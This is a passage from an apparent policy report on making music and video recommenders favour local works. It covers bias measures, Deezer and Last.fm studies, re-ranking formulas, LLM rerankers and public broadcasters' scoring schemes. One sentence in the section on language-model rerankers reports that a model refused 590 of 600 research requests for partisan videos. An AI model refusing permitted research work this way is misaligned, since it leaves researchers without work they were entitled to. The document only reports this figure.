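Ferraro and colleagues also removed some of the category labels and found that the ranking of systems changed little, because the missing labels affected every system. This is reassuring for a researcher comparing systems, but less so for a regulator with a fixed target, because missing labels can still change each company's score.

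Commonality is difficult to use in law because a single user who sees nothing eligible reduces it to zero, and any large service has such users. A second difficulty is that familiarity depends on the size of the category. A page of ten songs would cover less than 0.03% of the 35,000 that the CRTC planned to list. Commonality makes more sense for a short selection, such as 50 recent Quebec albums that editors want everyone to have a chance to hear.

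### Matching measures to purposes

If the aim is for people to find a French song when they look for one, catalogue share and a few test searches are enough. To support musicians' incomes, a regulator needs to measure consumption share. To promote a shared culture, it could use commonality with a short list, perhaps replacing the product in its formula with the proportion of users who reach a minimum familiarity.

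Some public aims concern something other than shares, such as the public value of a programme. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) describes how the Dutch public broadcaster NPO asks thousands of people every day about the public value of what they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. Swedish Radio has its journalists label stories that serve public-service goals. Unlike a quota, a survey can distinguish a good local programme from a dull one. But a programme that nobody has watched gets no rating, whereas a journalist can label it before it airs.

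Quebec's legislators and the CRTC both emphasise people who aren't searching. The measure that fits this best is the proportion of users whose exposure share reaches some minimum over a month, with separate figures for groups such as young listeners. It is also a fairer basis for a binding target than consumption, because the company controls what it displays. The company should still report click-through rates and consumption, which would show whether it had met the target with songs that few users wanted to hear.

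## Finding out what recommenders do to local works now

The case for changing a ranking is stronger if the ranking already pushes local works down. Outsiders rarely have the exposure data that would show whether it does, so researchers have trained standard algorithms on listening records and examined the resulting recommendations. The results depend on details such as the length of the recommendation list and who labelled the artists as local or not.

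### Recommended share minus played share

For each user u, let L(u) be the local share of the songs that u plays, and R(u) the local share of the K songs that the system recommends to u. With M users, the algorithmic bias is the average difference:

Bias = (1/M) × Σ (R(u) − L(u))

A positive bias means that the system recommends more local music than people already play. A bias of zero means that it is calibrated, but only on average. Suppose three listeners' plays are 50%, 10% and 0% local, and their recommendations are 30%, 20% and 10% local. The differences are −20, +10 and +10 points, so the bias is zero, even though the first listener is recommended much less local music than they play.

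The measure also takes present listening as its reference, so a recommender that matched habits formed under an earlier, skewed ranking would score zero.

Lesota and colleagues applied this test in 2022 to 13,000 users of Last.fm, a website where people log the music they play, in 20 countries. They compared two well-known algorithms. ItemKNN finds songs that share listeners with the songs a user already plays. NeuMF, a newer method, uses a neural network to learn a set of numbers for each user and each song, from which it predicts what the user will play. In every country, NeuMF recommended less local music than people were playing, whereas ItemKNN recommended more in most countries.

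### The same test with Deezer's listeners

Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* with data from Deezer, a streaming service where some of them worked. They randomly sampled 10,000 users each from France, Germany and Brazil. In March 2019, these users played about 565,000 different songs, for a total of roughly 4 million plays.

Deezer's listeners were very different from Last.fm's, who tend to be enthusiasts and mostly speak English. The Last.fm data included only 254 people in France, and just one of their ten most-played songs was in French. The others included Portishead's "Glory Box" and Radiohead's "Karma Police". Among Deezer's French users, six of the top ten were in French, most of them recent rap. In Brazil, local music's share of plays was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm.

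The team trained each algorithm 20 times per setting, varied the list from 10 to 100 songs, and tried training on all three countries together or on one at a time. With the Last.fm data and the original settings, they got much the same result as Lesota and colleagues. Then they changed the settings:

- **Different listeners.** With Deezer's data and lists of ten songs, both algorithms had a positive average bias in all three countries.
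- **Different training data.** When they trained on one country at a time with the Last.fm data, NeuMF's bias in Germany became positive and ItemKNN's in Brazil became negative. Training only on Brazilians therefore didn't guarantee more Brazilian music.
- **Longer lists.** In one case, NeuMF had a negative bias for lists of up to 45 songs and a positive one from 50 upwards. An inspector who checked the first ten songs would have disagreed with one who checked a long playlist.
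- **Another training run.** Neural networks start from random values, and NeuMF's results varied a lot between runs. For French Last.fm users, the bias was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

On Deezer, Brazil had the highest positive bias in almost every setting. Matrosova and colleagues suggest this may be because many Brazilian users listen almost entirely to local music.

### Three answers to what is French

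The team used three sources for each artist's nationality: Deezer's record of where the artist mainly works, its record of where the artist comes from, and MusicBrainz, an encyclopedia that volunteers edit. The local share depended heavily on the source:

| Listeners in | Label source | Plays with a label | Local share of labelled plays | Local share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Deezer, country of activity | 76% | 50% | 38% |
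| France | Deezer, country of origin | 75% | 34% | 26% |
| France | MusicBrainz | 76% | 38% | 29% |
| Germany | Deezer, country of activity | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Germany | Deezer, country of origin | 62% | 30% | 18% |
| Germany | MusicBrainz | 69% | 33% | 23% |
| Brazil | Deezer, country of activity | 41% | 48% | 19% |
| Brazil | Deezer, country of origin | 36% | 37% | 13% |
| Brazil | MusicBrainz | 38% | 38% | 14% |

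Half of French users' listening was to French artists under one definition of an artist's nationality, and one-third was under another. The proportion of plays that could be labelled was almost the same under both. A singer who was born in Brussels and made a career in Paris would be French under the first definition and Belgian under the second.

Missing labels create even more uncertainty. In Brazil, 59% of plays had no country of activity, so the true local share could be anywhere from 19% to 78%. Lesota and colleagues had left out unlabelled songs, which is safe only if local songs are as likely as foreign ones to have a label. (The labels that exist aren't always right either. A table in the paper, which takes its labels from MusicBrainz, lists the Norwegian band a-ha as Dutch.)

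In Germany, NeuMF's bias was negative when artists were classified by country of activity and positive when they were classified by country of origin. A small example shows how this can happen. A listener in Berlin plays 20 songs: six by artists from Germany, two by Austrians who work in Germany and 12 by foreigners working elsewhere. The system then recommends seven songs by artists from Germany and 13 by foreigners working elsewhere. The local share rises from 30% to 35% if it is measured by origin, but falls from 40% to 35% if it is measured by activity. Whether the system "favours German music" therefore depends on whether the Austrians count as local.

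These results are good evidence against simple claims in either direction, but weaker evidence for any claim about today's services. The listening data is from 2019 and mixes songs people chose with songs Deezer recommended. The team also tested research versions of two standard algorithms, not the system Deezer's users had. Still, anyone who claims that recommenders harm local music must now specify the list, the listeners and the labels.

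*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines how a Deezer model spreads its recommendations across songs from a set of Spotify playlists. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 when a few songs get nearly all of them, was 0.87. Songs that were common in the training data got more than their share of recommendations, and many rare ones got none. A recommender could plausibly push local songs down this way without any information about nationality, but only where local music is rare. In Brazil, favouring songs that are already popular might well help local music. The paper also cites figures for radio, in which 1% of new songs get 99.99% of plays, so this concentration is not unique to streaming.

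Streaming doesn't always displace local music. Porcaro and Monaldi (2025), in *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, note that Italian artists remained dominant in Italy as streaming grew. They interviewed 21 Italian listeners, who readily contrasted Italian music with an English and American standard but had little critical understanding of how recommendations work. Interviews like these can't measure bias, because listeners don't know what the system left out.

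### Quebec's and Canada's shares

Songs in French make up 8.5% of Quebec's 10,000 most-streamed songs, or about 850 titles. This share counts each title equally, however often it was streamed. Quebec's French Language Commissioner found that artists who sing in French received 12% of plays, which is closer to a consumption share.

A regulator can't tell from either number what the ranking did without also knowing what share of impressions French songs got. The formula from the previous section shows why, assuming that every play follows an impression. If French songs got 12% of plays from 8% of impressions, listeners played them about 1.6 times as often per impression as other songs, which would suggest that the service was showing too few. If they got the same 12% of plays from 20% of impressions, listeners played them only about half as often per impression as other songs, and the service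 could fairly say that it was already promoting them.

Even impression data wouldn't fully explain the cause, because the service might be showing French songs only to fans. To find out what a different ranking would do, someone has to change the ranking for some users and compare them with similar users who keep the old one.

Music Canada, which represents record companies, has used Canadian figures for the opposite purpose. It commissioned the economist Will Page to study the 10,000 artists Canadians stream most. Nearly 1,000 of them are Canadian, as are 100 of the top 1,000, so Canadian artists aren't confined to the less popular end of the list. Music Canada concludes that "listeners are choosing Canadian music" in what it calls an unregulated market.

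But this inference, like the one from Quebec's low share, lacks a comparison with other rankings. If 10% of artists are Canadian under the current ranking, the figure might be 15% or 7% under another. It is also hard to say whether 10% is a lot. It is about 20 times Canada's share of the world's population, but a cultural nationalist might reasonably expect Canadians to listen to more of one another's music than that. Like Quebec's 8.5%, the 10% isn't a share of plays.

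Arguments about quotas should give more attention to the study's finding that Canadian artists get almost ten streams abroad for every one at home. If other countries made their recommenders favour local music, Canadian artists could lose some of their streams abroad, though the losses would probably fall mostly on a few stars.

Many things besides ranking influence what people play. Nordicity's *Canadian Media Production, and the Music Industries in the Global Marketplace* (2026) lists word of mouth, existing demand, search engines and the mood of the moment alongside recommenders. Its example is *Heated Rivalry*, a Canadian television series about a gay romance between hockey players. Fans of the original novels built up interest online before the series came out, and it reached number one on the Canadian service Crave. HBO Max bought the US rights nine days before the premiere, which left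 little time for promotion, but the series still became one of HBO Max's top five scripted debuts of 2025. A recommender may have brought in more viewers once this existing audience was watching.

According to the same report, 64% of Quebecers aged 15 to 29 watch content from outside Quebec, against 35% across all age groups. This presumably means people who mainly watch such content, since almost everyone watches some. A comparison of age groups can't show whether the apps cause the difference. Young people use them more, but they also differ from older people in their friends, their knowledge of English and what they grew up watching.

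### European catalogues and European viewing

Europe has better data for video, because the European Audiovisual Observatory, a research body of the Council of Europe, compares what services stock with what people watch. Grece and Tran, in *Promotion of European works*, used catalogues from June 2024 and viewing on subscription services in nine EU countries from January to September of that year. The catalogue figures are shares of titles, and the viewing figures are shares of hours:

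| Origin of the work | Films: catalogue | Films: viewing | TV seasons: catalogue | TV seasons: viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's own country | 7% | 11% | 3% | 8% |
| Other EU countries | 16% | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Other European countries | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| United States | 51% | 57% | 53% | 62% |
| Rest of the world | 17% | 12% | 24% | 14% |

People watch series from their own country more than twice as much as the number of titles would suggest, so recommenders don't hold national works below their share of the catalogue, whatever other effects they have. Works from other EU countries do badly, and are the European works people watch least relative to supply. Europe's 30% quota counts both kinds equally, so a service in France can meet much of it with Danish and Polish films.

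The European Audiovisual Observatory's accounts of this period seem to contradict each other. Grece and Tran describe European works' shares of catalogues and viewing as similar. *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (2025), which covers the same countries and months, reports that EU works had a smaller share of viewing than of catalogues in every country except Poland and Spain.

Most of the difference seems to come from mixing films with series. In the table, EU works make up 23% of film titles and 22% of film viewing, and 13% of TV seasons and 14% of TV viewing, so the shares nearly match within each format. But films made up 84% of titles across European catalogues in early 2025, which would put EU works at about 21% of all titles. Series get 78% of viewing time, so EU works make up only 16% of all viewing. A regulator who saw only this five-point gap might blame the recommender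 for people's preference for series.

Part of the disadvantage arises before any ranking. Grece (2025), in *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues*, counted almost 200,000 different films and TV seasons available on demand in the EU, of which 46% were European. But the average EU title was in fewer catalogues than the average American one, so European works made up only 32% of what the catalogues offered. In Slovenia, EU works were 11% of the offer, and the Slovenian share of those rounded to zero. Changing the ranking could do little for Slovenian films there, because hardly any were available to rank.

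Viewing can also shift while catalogues barely change. European works made up 30% of viewing time in the Observatory's first report on viewing, according to Digital TV Europe (2024), and 25% in the second. Their share of catalogues was 31% in the companion report to the first, and 32% in 2025. The reports may not be fully comparable, but the drop suggests that a stable catalogue share is not reliable evidence of stable viewing.

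A few hits can move these numbers. In the 2024 data, fewer than 0.1% of works accounted for about 14% of viewing time. Pressetext's *40 Prozent Originalinhalte bei Fernsehstaffeln* reports that the Observatory's third report, published on 19 November 2026, found viewing to be much more concentrated for EU works than for works from anywhere else. One successful Spanish series could therefore raise the EU share for a year even if services don't change how they rank European works.

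The third report also found that the services' own productions get 44% of TV viewing and 22% of film viewing. Netflix has an incentive to put its own series at the top of the page, but it also spends heavily on making series that people want to watch. Viewing figures alone can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of the series' appeal.

Separating them requires data on what the services displayed, which the Observatory's figures on catalogues and viewing leave out. An audit would record which titles filled the most visible places on each home page, and compare local works' share of those places with their shares of the catalogue and of viewing. If French series made up 3% of a catalogue, 3% of the top places and 8% of viewing, French viewers would be seeking them out despite ordinary placement. If the series instead held 12% of the top places, the service would already be promoting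 them, and a rule requiring 10% would change nothing.

### Language models as recommenders

Chatbots bring another kind of bias, because they learn from text as well as from what people play. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, for the "Top 100" bands, singers, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers, and then asked which country each came from. The lists were heavily Western, especially American, and included almost no musicians from Asia or Africa. The composers were more often European, but a surprising number were American.

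Asking in another language made little difference. Spanish prompts produced slightly more musicians from Spain and South America, and Chinese prompts slightly more from China. Mixtral's lists were a little more varied than ChatGPT's, but more of its extra African musicians came from English-speaking countries than from French-speaking ones. So a Montrealer who asks a chatbot in French for music can't assume it will recommend music in French.

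Kruspe also had the models rate every country's music on qualities such as creativity, complexity and global influence. Western countries, above all the United States, scored highest, and African and Asian countries scored much lower. The main exception was "tradition", where countries such as India did better.

Asking for the "Top 100" singers is asking for famous ones, though, and Kruspe acknowledges that users may expect the answers they got. Someone who names five favourite Quebec bands and asks for a sixth gives the model much more information about their taste. Both models are also several generations old, so the size of the bias needs to be measured again in current chatbots.

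Music services can also use language models to write a description of each listener's taste, which then guides the recommendations. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 64 Deezer employees. Three models (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote four profiles per person, using 15 of the person's most-played songs from periods ranging from 30 days to a year. Participants rated how well each of these 12 profiles matched their own taste on a scale from 1 to 7, and also rated five profiles of other people as a check.

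People thought the profile described them better when more of the 15 songs were American, and worse when more were rap. These are correlations, and people who play a lot of American music may simply have tastes that are easier to put into words. Sguerra and colleagues therefore adjusted for each person's usual genres, age and breadth of taste. Rap still went with lower ratings for all three models. Belgian music went with lower ratings for Llama but made little difference for the other two, while Canadian music went with higher ratings for Llama and DeepSeek but not reliably for Gemini. All three models got the same metadata about the songs, so these differences suggest that the metadata isn't the only problem.

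The study included only 64 people, all from one company, so the effects for individual countries are very uncertain. It is also unclear how much a poor description matters, because profiles that people rated highly led to only slightly better recommendations, and DeepSeek showed no such link. The evidence that the descriptions have a national bias is stronger than the evidence that this bias changes what people hear.

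Listeners can read and correct a written profile, which is one advantage it has over a neural network's string of numbers. One participant was sad that the profiles left out Afrobeat and carioca funk, a Brazilian style. The participant loved both but seldom streamed them, mainly because they didn't know how to find good tracks.

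## Building the target into the ranking

Suppose a music service has to raise French songs from 10% to 20% of the impressions it gives listeners in Quebec. If the rule leaves the method to the service, its engineers have to decide where in the system to make the change. They can act in six places:

| Place | A change that favours French songs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Fetch at least 100 French songs among each listener's 500 candidates | The songs may still score too low to appear |
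| Training objective | Penalise the model during training when its lists contain too few French songs | A new target means training the model again |
| Score bonus | Add a fixed amount to every French song's score | The resulting share drifts as scores change |
| Re-ranking | Swap French songs into the final list until it has enough | It can use only the candidates it receives |
| Page layout | Move rows with more French songs up the page | It moves whole rows, including their other songs |
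| Editorial shelves | Have editors pick French songs for a row or playlist | Editors can't choose separately for every listener |

### Filling the candidate pool

The experience of Feed.fm, which supplies licensed music to other companies' apps, shows why the pool matters for language. Its system looks for songs that sound like a starting song. When given a Latin pop song in Spanish, it returned one in English with a similar tempo and vocal tone, and a professional curator rejected it because of the language. *Nearest but Not Dearest* (Sandler, 2026) reports that four curators rejected 38% of 1,200 such recommendations. Just over half of the rejections concerned style, tempo or mood, and another 37% concerned things the system couldn't detect from the sound, such as language or a Christmas theme.

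Feed.fm spent days improving a filter on the candidate pool, using the complaints about language and similar matters, and weeks adjusting how the system measures similarity, using the complaints about sound. A month later, the curators rejected 29%. Problems that the filter could fix accounted for about four of the nine points gained. The gain may be smaller for other songs, because the test used the same starting songs as the original feedback and wasn't blind. Still, a service that matches songs by sound can't rely on that matching to account for language, and a filter on the pool also covers search as well as recommendations.

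Reserving places for local songs guarantees them a share but doesn't determine which local songs benefit. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues simulated 1,000 users of a social network for 60 days under seven feed designs in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026). One design, which gave 60% of each feed to accounts the user followed and ranked posts by popularity, shifted visibility towards creators who already had many followers. The simulated users picked posts from their feeds at random, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real listeners. But a service that reserved a fifth of its places for French songs and filled them by popularity could easily promote the same few stars to everyone.

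Engineers can also build the aim into the model while it learns:

Training loss = prediction error + c × shortfall of local works

Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so a larger c puts more weight on avoiding a shortfall. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* surveys similar methods for reducing a system's bias towards popular items. One penalises the model when its predictions of what users want rise and fall with popularity. Engineers who use training to meet a legal target can't tell from c what share will result, so they have to train, measure and try again. It is usually easier to leave the model unchanged and change how its scores are used.

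### What a local place costs

Suppose a page has room for four songs and the system has five candidates, each scored by the predicted probability that the listener will play it. Three are foreign, with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and two are local, with scores of 0.70 and 0.55. Without any rule, the system shows the three foreign songs and the better-scoring local one, for a total score of 3.25. If the page must include two local songs, the one at 0.55 replaces the foreign song at 0.80, and the total falls to 3.00.

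A bonus can produce the same selection. It turns the score into a weighted objective:

New score = predicted engagement + b × L

L is 1 for a local song and 0 for any other. With b at 0.20, the second local song reaches 0.75 and still loses to the foreign song at 0.80. Any b above 0.25 gets it onto the page. (Such a bonus also lifts the better local song from last place to first, unless the service uses the bonus only to choose the four songs and then sorts them by their original scores.)

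The quota version is a constrained objective, in which n is the number of local songs on the page and m is the required number:

Maximise the sum of the scores, subject to n ≥ m

The standard way to solve this is to fold the condition into the objective with a multiplier, λ:

Sum of the scores + λ × (n − m)

For A, m is 2. At λ = 0.25, the original page scores 3.25 + 0.25 × (1 − 2) = 3.00, and the page with two local songs scores 3.00 + 0.25 × (2 − 2) = 3.00. The pages tie, and at any higher λ the second page scores higher. The multiplier λ therefore acts as a bonus for each local song, and its smallest sufficient value equals the expected plays lost by requiring the last local song, which is 0.25 each time A opens the page. Over a million such pages, that would be 250,000 plays.

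λ can help a regulator judge a company's claim that a target would ruin its service. If λ is 0.01, the local songs are nearly as attractive as the ones they replace. If it is 0.40, listeners are giving up songs they would much rather hear. But λ depends on the model's predictions, which may be too low for songs that few people have had a chance to play. If A would actually play the second local song with a probability of 0.75, the rule reduces expected plays by 0.05, not 0.25. A service can check a prediction by showing the song to some listeners and counting the plays.

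No bonus could put three local songs on A's page, because the pool contains only two. A company that says it can't meet a target may therefore need a different pool or more licences before it changes the ranking.

Bonuses and quotas behave differently when songs and tastes change. A bonus of 0.25 limits how much predicted engagement the service sacrifices for any one place, but the local share can rise or fall. A quota fixes the share, and the sacrifice can become very large for a listener with no suitable local songs. Engineers can combine the two by adjusting the bonus as results come in:

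New λ = old λ + step × (target share − measured share)

If French songs have 18% of impressions and the target is 20%, λ rises a little. If they have 23%, λ falls, but never below zero. This keeps the service near its target, so nobody has to find the right bonus in advance.

### How an average target misses listener A

A second listener, B, already likes local music. B's local songs score 0.88, 0.84 and 0.70, and B's foreign songs score 0.86 and 0.80. The best page for B has two local songs and a total score of 3.38. Together, A and B see three local songs in eight places.

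Now suppose the rule requires local songs to fill half of all places across both listeners, so the service needs one more. Giving A a second local song reduces engagement by 0.25, while giving B a third reduces it by only 0.10, because a song at 0.70 replaces one at 0.80. To lose as little engagement as possible, the service will choose B.

| Rule | Local songs for A | Local songs for B | Total score |
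|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 2 | 6.63 |
| Half of all places, on average | 1 | 3 | 6.53 |
| At least two places for each listener | 2 | 2 | 6.38 |

The service complies with the average rule, but the page doesn't change for the listener the policy was meant to reach. This can happen without anyone cheating. An ordinary optimizer selects B because the rule gives a local song the same value wherever it appears, and B's local song lowers the ranking score less.

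Giving every listener the same bonus doesn't solve this. With a bonus of 0.15, B gets a third local song and A gets no more. With a bonus of 0.26, A gets a second local song, but B still gets a third, and the total falls to 6.28. A minimum for each listener works better because each listener then has a separate multiplier, which is 0.25 for A and zero for B, whose page already complies.

Another solution is to multiply listeners' shares of local songs instead of averaging them, as Ferraro and colleagues do with users' familiarity with a category. If one of A's four songs is local and three of B's four are, the product is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If each listener gets two, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An optimizer that maximised this product would move B's extra local song to A.

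The minimum for each listener lowers the total score by two and a half times as much as the average rule, and the whole loss falls on A, who likes local music least. A might skip the song. One compromise is to require the second local song only when the pool contains one that scores above, say, 0.50, and meanwhile to look for better candidates for A. If the pool also held a local song that scored 0.78 for A, the loss would be 0.10 instead of 0.25.

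### Two methods from 2018

Much of the research on re-ranking starts from two methods published in 2018. Harald Steck of Netflix proposed the first in *Calibrated Recommendations*, to match each list to the user's past mix of genres. If someone watches mostly romances, a system that only maximises predicted engagement tends to fill the list with them, because a romance is the safer choice for each place.

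Steck's method chooses the list that maximises:

(1 − β) × sum of the scores − β × Σ p(g) ln(p(g)/q(g))

Here p(g) is the share of category g in the user's history, q(g) is its share in the list, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to calibration. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes match. Steck blends 1% of p into q so that the formula never divides by zero when a list leaves out a category. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the method builds the list one item at a time, adding whichever item raises the total most.

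For a cultural rule, a mix chosen by the regulator could replace the user's history as p. If p is half local and half foreign, A's original page has a penalty of about 0.14 and the page with two local songs has none. The second page scores higher when β is above about 0.64. Calibrating to A's own history works against the rule. If 10% of A's past plays were local, the penalty is 0.07 with one local song and 0.36 with two. The penalty for showing no local songs would be about as large as for showing two, so calibration would at least stop a service from dropping local music entirely.

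The second method is about positions. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims let the system choose probabilities instead of a single order. P(i, r) is the probability that item i appears at rank r, s(i) is its score, and w(r) is the attention that rank gets. The system then maximises:

Σ s(i) × P(i, r) × w(r)

The sum runs over all items and ranks. Each item's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must each rank's. Items that don't fit on the page go to ranks that get no attention. Singh and Joachims added constraints on exposure, for example that two groups get equal exposure per item, or exposure in proportion to their relevance. The second would again tie the target largely to past taste. A cultural rule could instead require local songs to get at least 30% of total exposure. All these conditions are linear, so standard software can solve the problem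 quickly and turn the solution into a lottery over ordinary rankings.

On A's page, with the logarithmic position weights from the chapter on measurement, one local song in first place gets 39% of the exposure, more than the 36% that two local songs in the last two places get together. To reach exactly 30% with one local song, the lottery that least reduces the ranking's quality puts it first on about 37% of visits and second on the rest. An inspector who looked at a single page couldn't tell whether the service complied, because the rule holds only on average over many visits.

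### Matching each listener's taste for hits

Engineers often suggest reducing a system's preference for hits, because local works by newcomers are unpopular almost by definition. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, which researchers from the University of Amsterdam and Amazon Music released in April 2026, gives a reason to be careful. The paper extends calibration from genres to popularity. If 80% of the items recommended to someone have fewer than 500 plays, about 80% of that person's past choices should too. The error is the squared gap between the two percentages, averaged over several play-count cutoffs.

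The paper's method, SPREE, acts inside the model without retraining it. The researchers first made up some viewing histories that contained only popular items and others that contained only obscure ones. They ran both through the recommender and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it calculates on the way to a recommendation. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, that points from popular to obscure. When a real user arrives, the system shifts the activations x along it:

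New x = x + λ × f(x) × v

Here λ sets the overall strength, and f(x) estimates whether this user's recommendations are too popular or too obscure. Someone whose list contains too many hits gets more obscure items, and someone who wants more hits gets them.

The tests used past data on films, beers and places people visited in Tokyo. When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 10%, SPREE reduced the popularity error by 4% to 16%. A version that pushed everyone towards obscure items by the same amount more than doubled the error on two of the four datasets. One reason is that, on three of the datasets, the original recommender already offered items less popular than users' past choices, so reducing popularity further for everyone was the wrong correction.

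SPREE left the overall popularity of the recommendations almost unchanged. It mostly moved obscure items from people who didn't want them to people who did. A local newcomer could therefore reach better-matched listeners without gaining exposure overall. SPREE also has the same problem as A and B, since the people who already seek out unfamiliar music would get most of it. The paper suggests extending the method to "exposure to minority content", and an engineer could similarly look for a direction from foreign to local songs. This work doesn't show that such a direction exists, or that shifting along it would find songs that listeners like.

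### Giving a language model a written objective

Engineers can describe the aim in words instead of writing a formula, and ask a language model to reorder the candidates. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this on political videos in June 2026, in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. They started from the YouTube viewing histories of American adults. Earlier research had replayed these histories with automated accounts and recorded up to 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each one. The resulting data covered 97 people and 9,848 sessions, each with ten watched videos and a set of candidates.

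Three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, reordered the candidate videos using short summaries of them, under two instructions. The first was only to match the person's recent viewing. The second was to stay relevant but broaden the range of topics and political views, and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

The main results cover people whose recent viewing leaned right, because there were fewer sessions that leaned left. Each figure is the probability that a video of the stated kind ranks above one that isn't, so a random order would score 0.50:

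| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Match viewing only | With the written constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to what the person watched next | 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| On the person's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.24 to 0.43 |

The written constraints worked best on extreme content, which all three models moved much lower in the ranking. The constraints removed most of the extra personalisation that the models had gained under the first instruction, but the constrained rankings were still at least as relevant as YouTube's own order on both measures.

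That comparison favors the method more than it appears to. YouTube doesn't try to rank videos by similarity to the next one watched, and it scores no better than chance on that measure, so matching it is easy. Nobody watched videos from the new lists, so the study can't show how much the constraints would reduce clicks or viewing time. The labels are also rough, since people agreed with the classifier on 62% of the videos it labeled conspiratorial or extreme.

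The instruction to broaden political views increased political variety near the top of the list compared with the unconstrained models, but the resulting variety didn't differ reliably from YouTube's. The instruction mostly undid a narrowing that the language models had introduced.

The same instruction also had different effects in different models. When told to match viewing, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 moved extreme videos up, but GPT-5.6 Sol didn't. When Ghasemian and colleagues asked for partisan videos in a separate experiment, Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. A service could therefore change what people see by switching models, without editing the instruction. A regulator would have to check the resulting lists. Dictating the wording of the instruction would come close to prescribing an algorithm, which Canada's law forbids.

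Ordinary code can enforce a rule like "two local songs in four" with less computation than a language model. A language model could be more useful for aims that the official labels don't cover, such as finding a viewer a thriller that is actually set in Toronto. It could also choose which local songs suit A while ordinary code ensures there are two.

### Broadcasters that write their own objective

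Public broadcasters are unusual in having a public remit and also running the recommender. They can see the logs, change the scores and ask their own editors what the remit means. Their aims concern breadth and quality more than a work's origin, so their experience is mainly useful for learning how to turn a judgement into a score.

Sweden's public radio, Sveriges Radio, has one of the clearest systems. Its editors rate every news story before publication, as Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, explains:

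- **Size of the news:** extraordinary, large, standard or light.
- **Public service value:** whether, for example, the reporter was on location, covered a neglected community or included the people affected.
- **Life span:** short, standard or long.

The system turns the ratings into points and ranks stories by them. An important story with high public service value might start with 25 points and go to the top. Its points fall from the moment it appears, so a fresh story of ordinary value can overtake it a couple of hours later. Local newsrooms do their own rating, partly to avoid a bias towards the capital. In September 2020 they began letting the system order their playlists, which editors had previously ordered by hand.

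At first, editors rated most stories "standard", so their ratings did little to help the algorithm rank them. Any scheme that depends on human scores can fail in this way. If every local film gets three stars out of five, giving the stars more weight won't change how those films rank against each other.

In an analysis of 32,600 clips, stories rated highly for both news value and public service value had 30% to 40% more listening, according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024). This doesn't show that listeners prefer public service journalism, because big news attracts listeners anyway and, where the algorithm orders the stories, highly rated ones are also placed higher. To separate these effects, Swedish Radio would have to move some stories up or down at random.

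The ratings may have changed reporters' work more than they changed the ranking. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023, found that reporters spent less time at their desks and used more sound from the places they covered. It attributes the system's main effects on the organisation to the rating categories and the monitoring that came with them, rather than to the sorting. A list of scored attributes can therefore change what people make, which is encouraging if the attributes describe good journalism, but a badly chosen one would do harm well beyond the ranking.

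Rating everything by hand is slow. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, compared how language models and experienced editors from several European public broadcasters rated news articles for diversity, depth, attention to the future and relevance across borders. They found a "promising alignment". *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* proposes instead to survey a representative national sample about the value of news items and use software to estimate scores for the items nobody rated. These estimates would help with a weakness of the Dutch broadcaster's daily poll, which can cover only what people have already watched.

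The Flemish government's contract with the public broadcaster, VRT, requires it to develop a recommender that broadens people's tastes. According to *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025), VRT measures this with a "taste score". The score is 0 if everything a viewer watches falls into one of six categories, such as fiction, and 100 if their viewing is spread evenly over all six. Among viewers who started with a low score, it doubled from September to December 2022.

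This is weak evidence that the recommender worked. Editors were broadening the selection by hand at the same time, and Iordache and colleagues report no comparison group. People with unusually low scores also tend to move toward the average on their own. Someone who watched a single crime series in September would score 0, and would probably have watched something else by December whatever the system recommended.

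VRT's staff also found the aim awkward. One market researcher said that a commercial company could simply give people more of the same, whereas trying to broaden their tastes made it harder to build a recommender that performs well. A director wanted to go further and give programmes extra weight for their public value. Currently, a programme about how sport brings communities together counts the same as a football match.

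British regulation doesn't require the BBC to broaden anyone's taste through its recommender, and BBC executives put growth first. The chief product officer told the researchers that the algorithm should first identify what people like, and that breadth comes after the BBC has "earned our place". Although the BBC both runs the system and holds the public remit, it is evidently still under pressure to pursue engagement. It competes with Netflix for viewers' time, and it can't serve the public if nobody watches.

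The BBC builds its values into its recommendations mainly through "business rules" that filter and weight them. These rules can promote chosen programmes, block old ones, or hold back programmes about suicide unless they are highly relevant to the viewer. Editors still decide the order of the rows and pick everything in many of them. In rows such as "New and Trending", editors choose the programmes and an algorithm orders them for each viewer. The same arrangement would suit a local-content rule, since people would decide which programmes deserve a place and the software would match them to the viewers they suit best.

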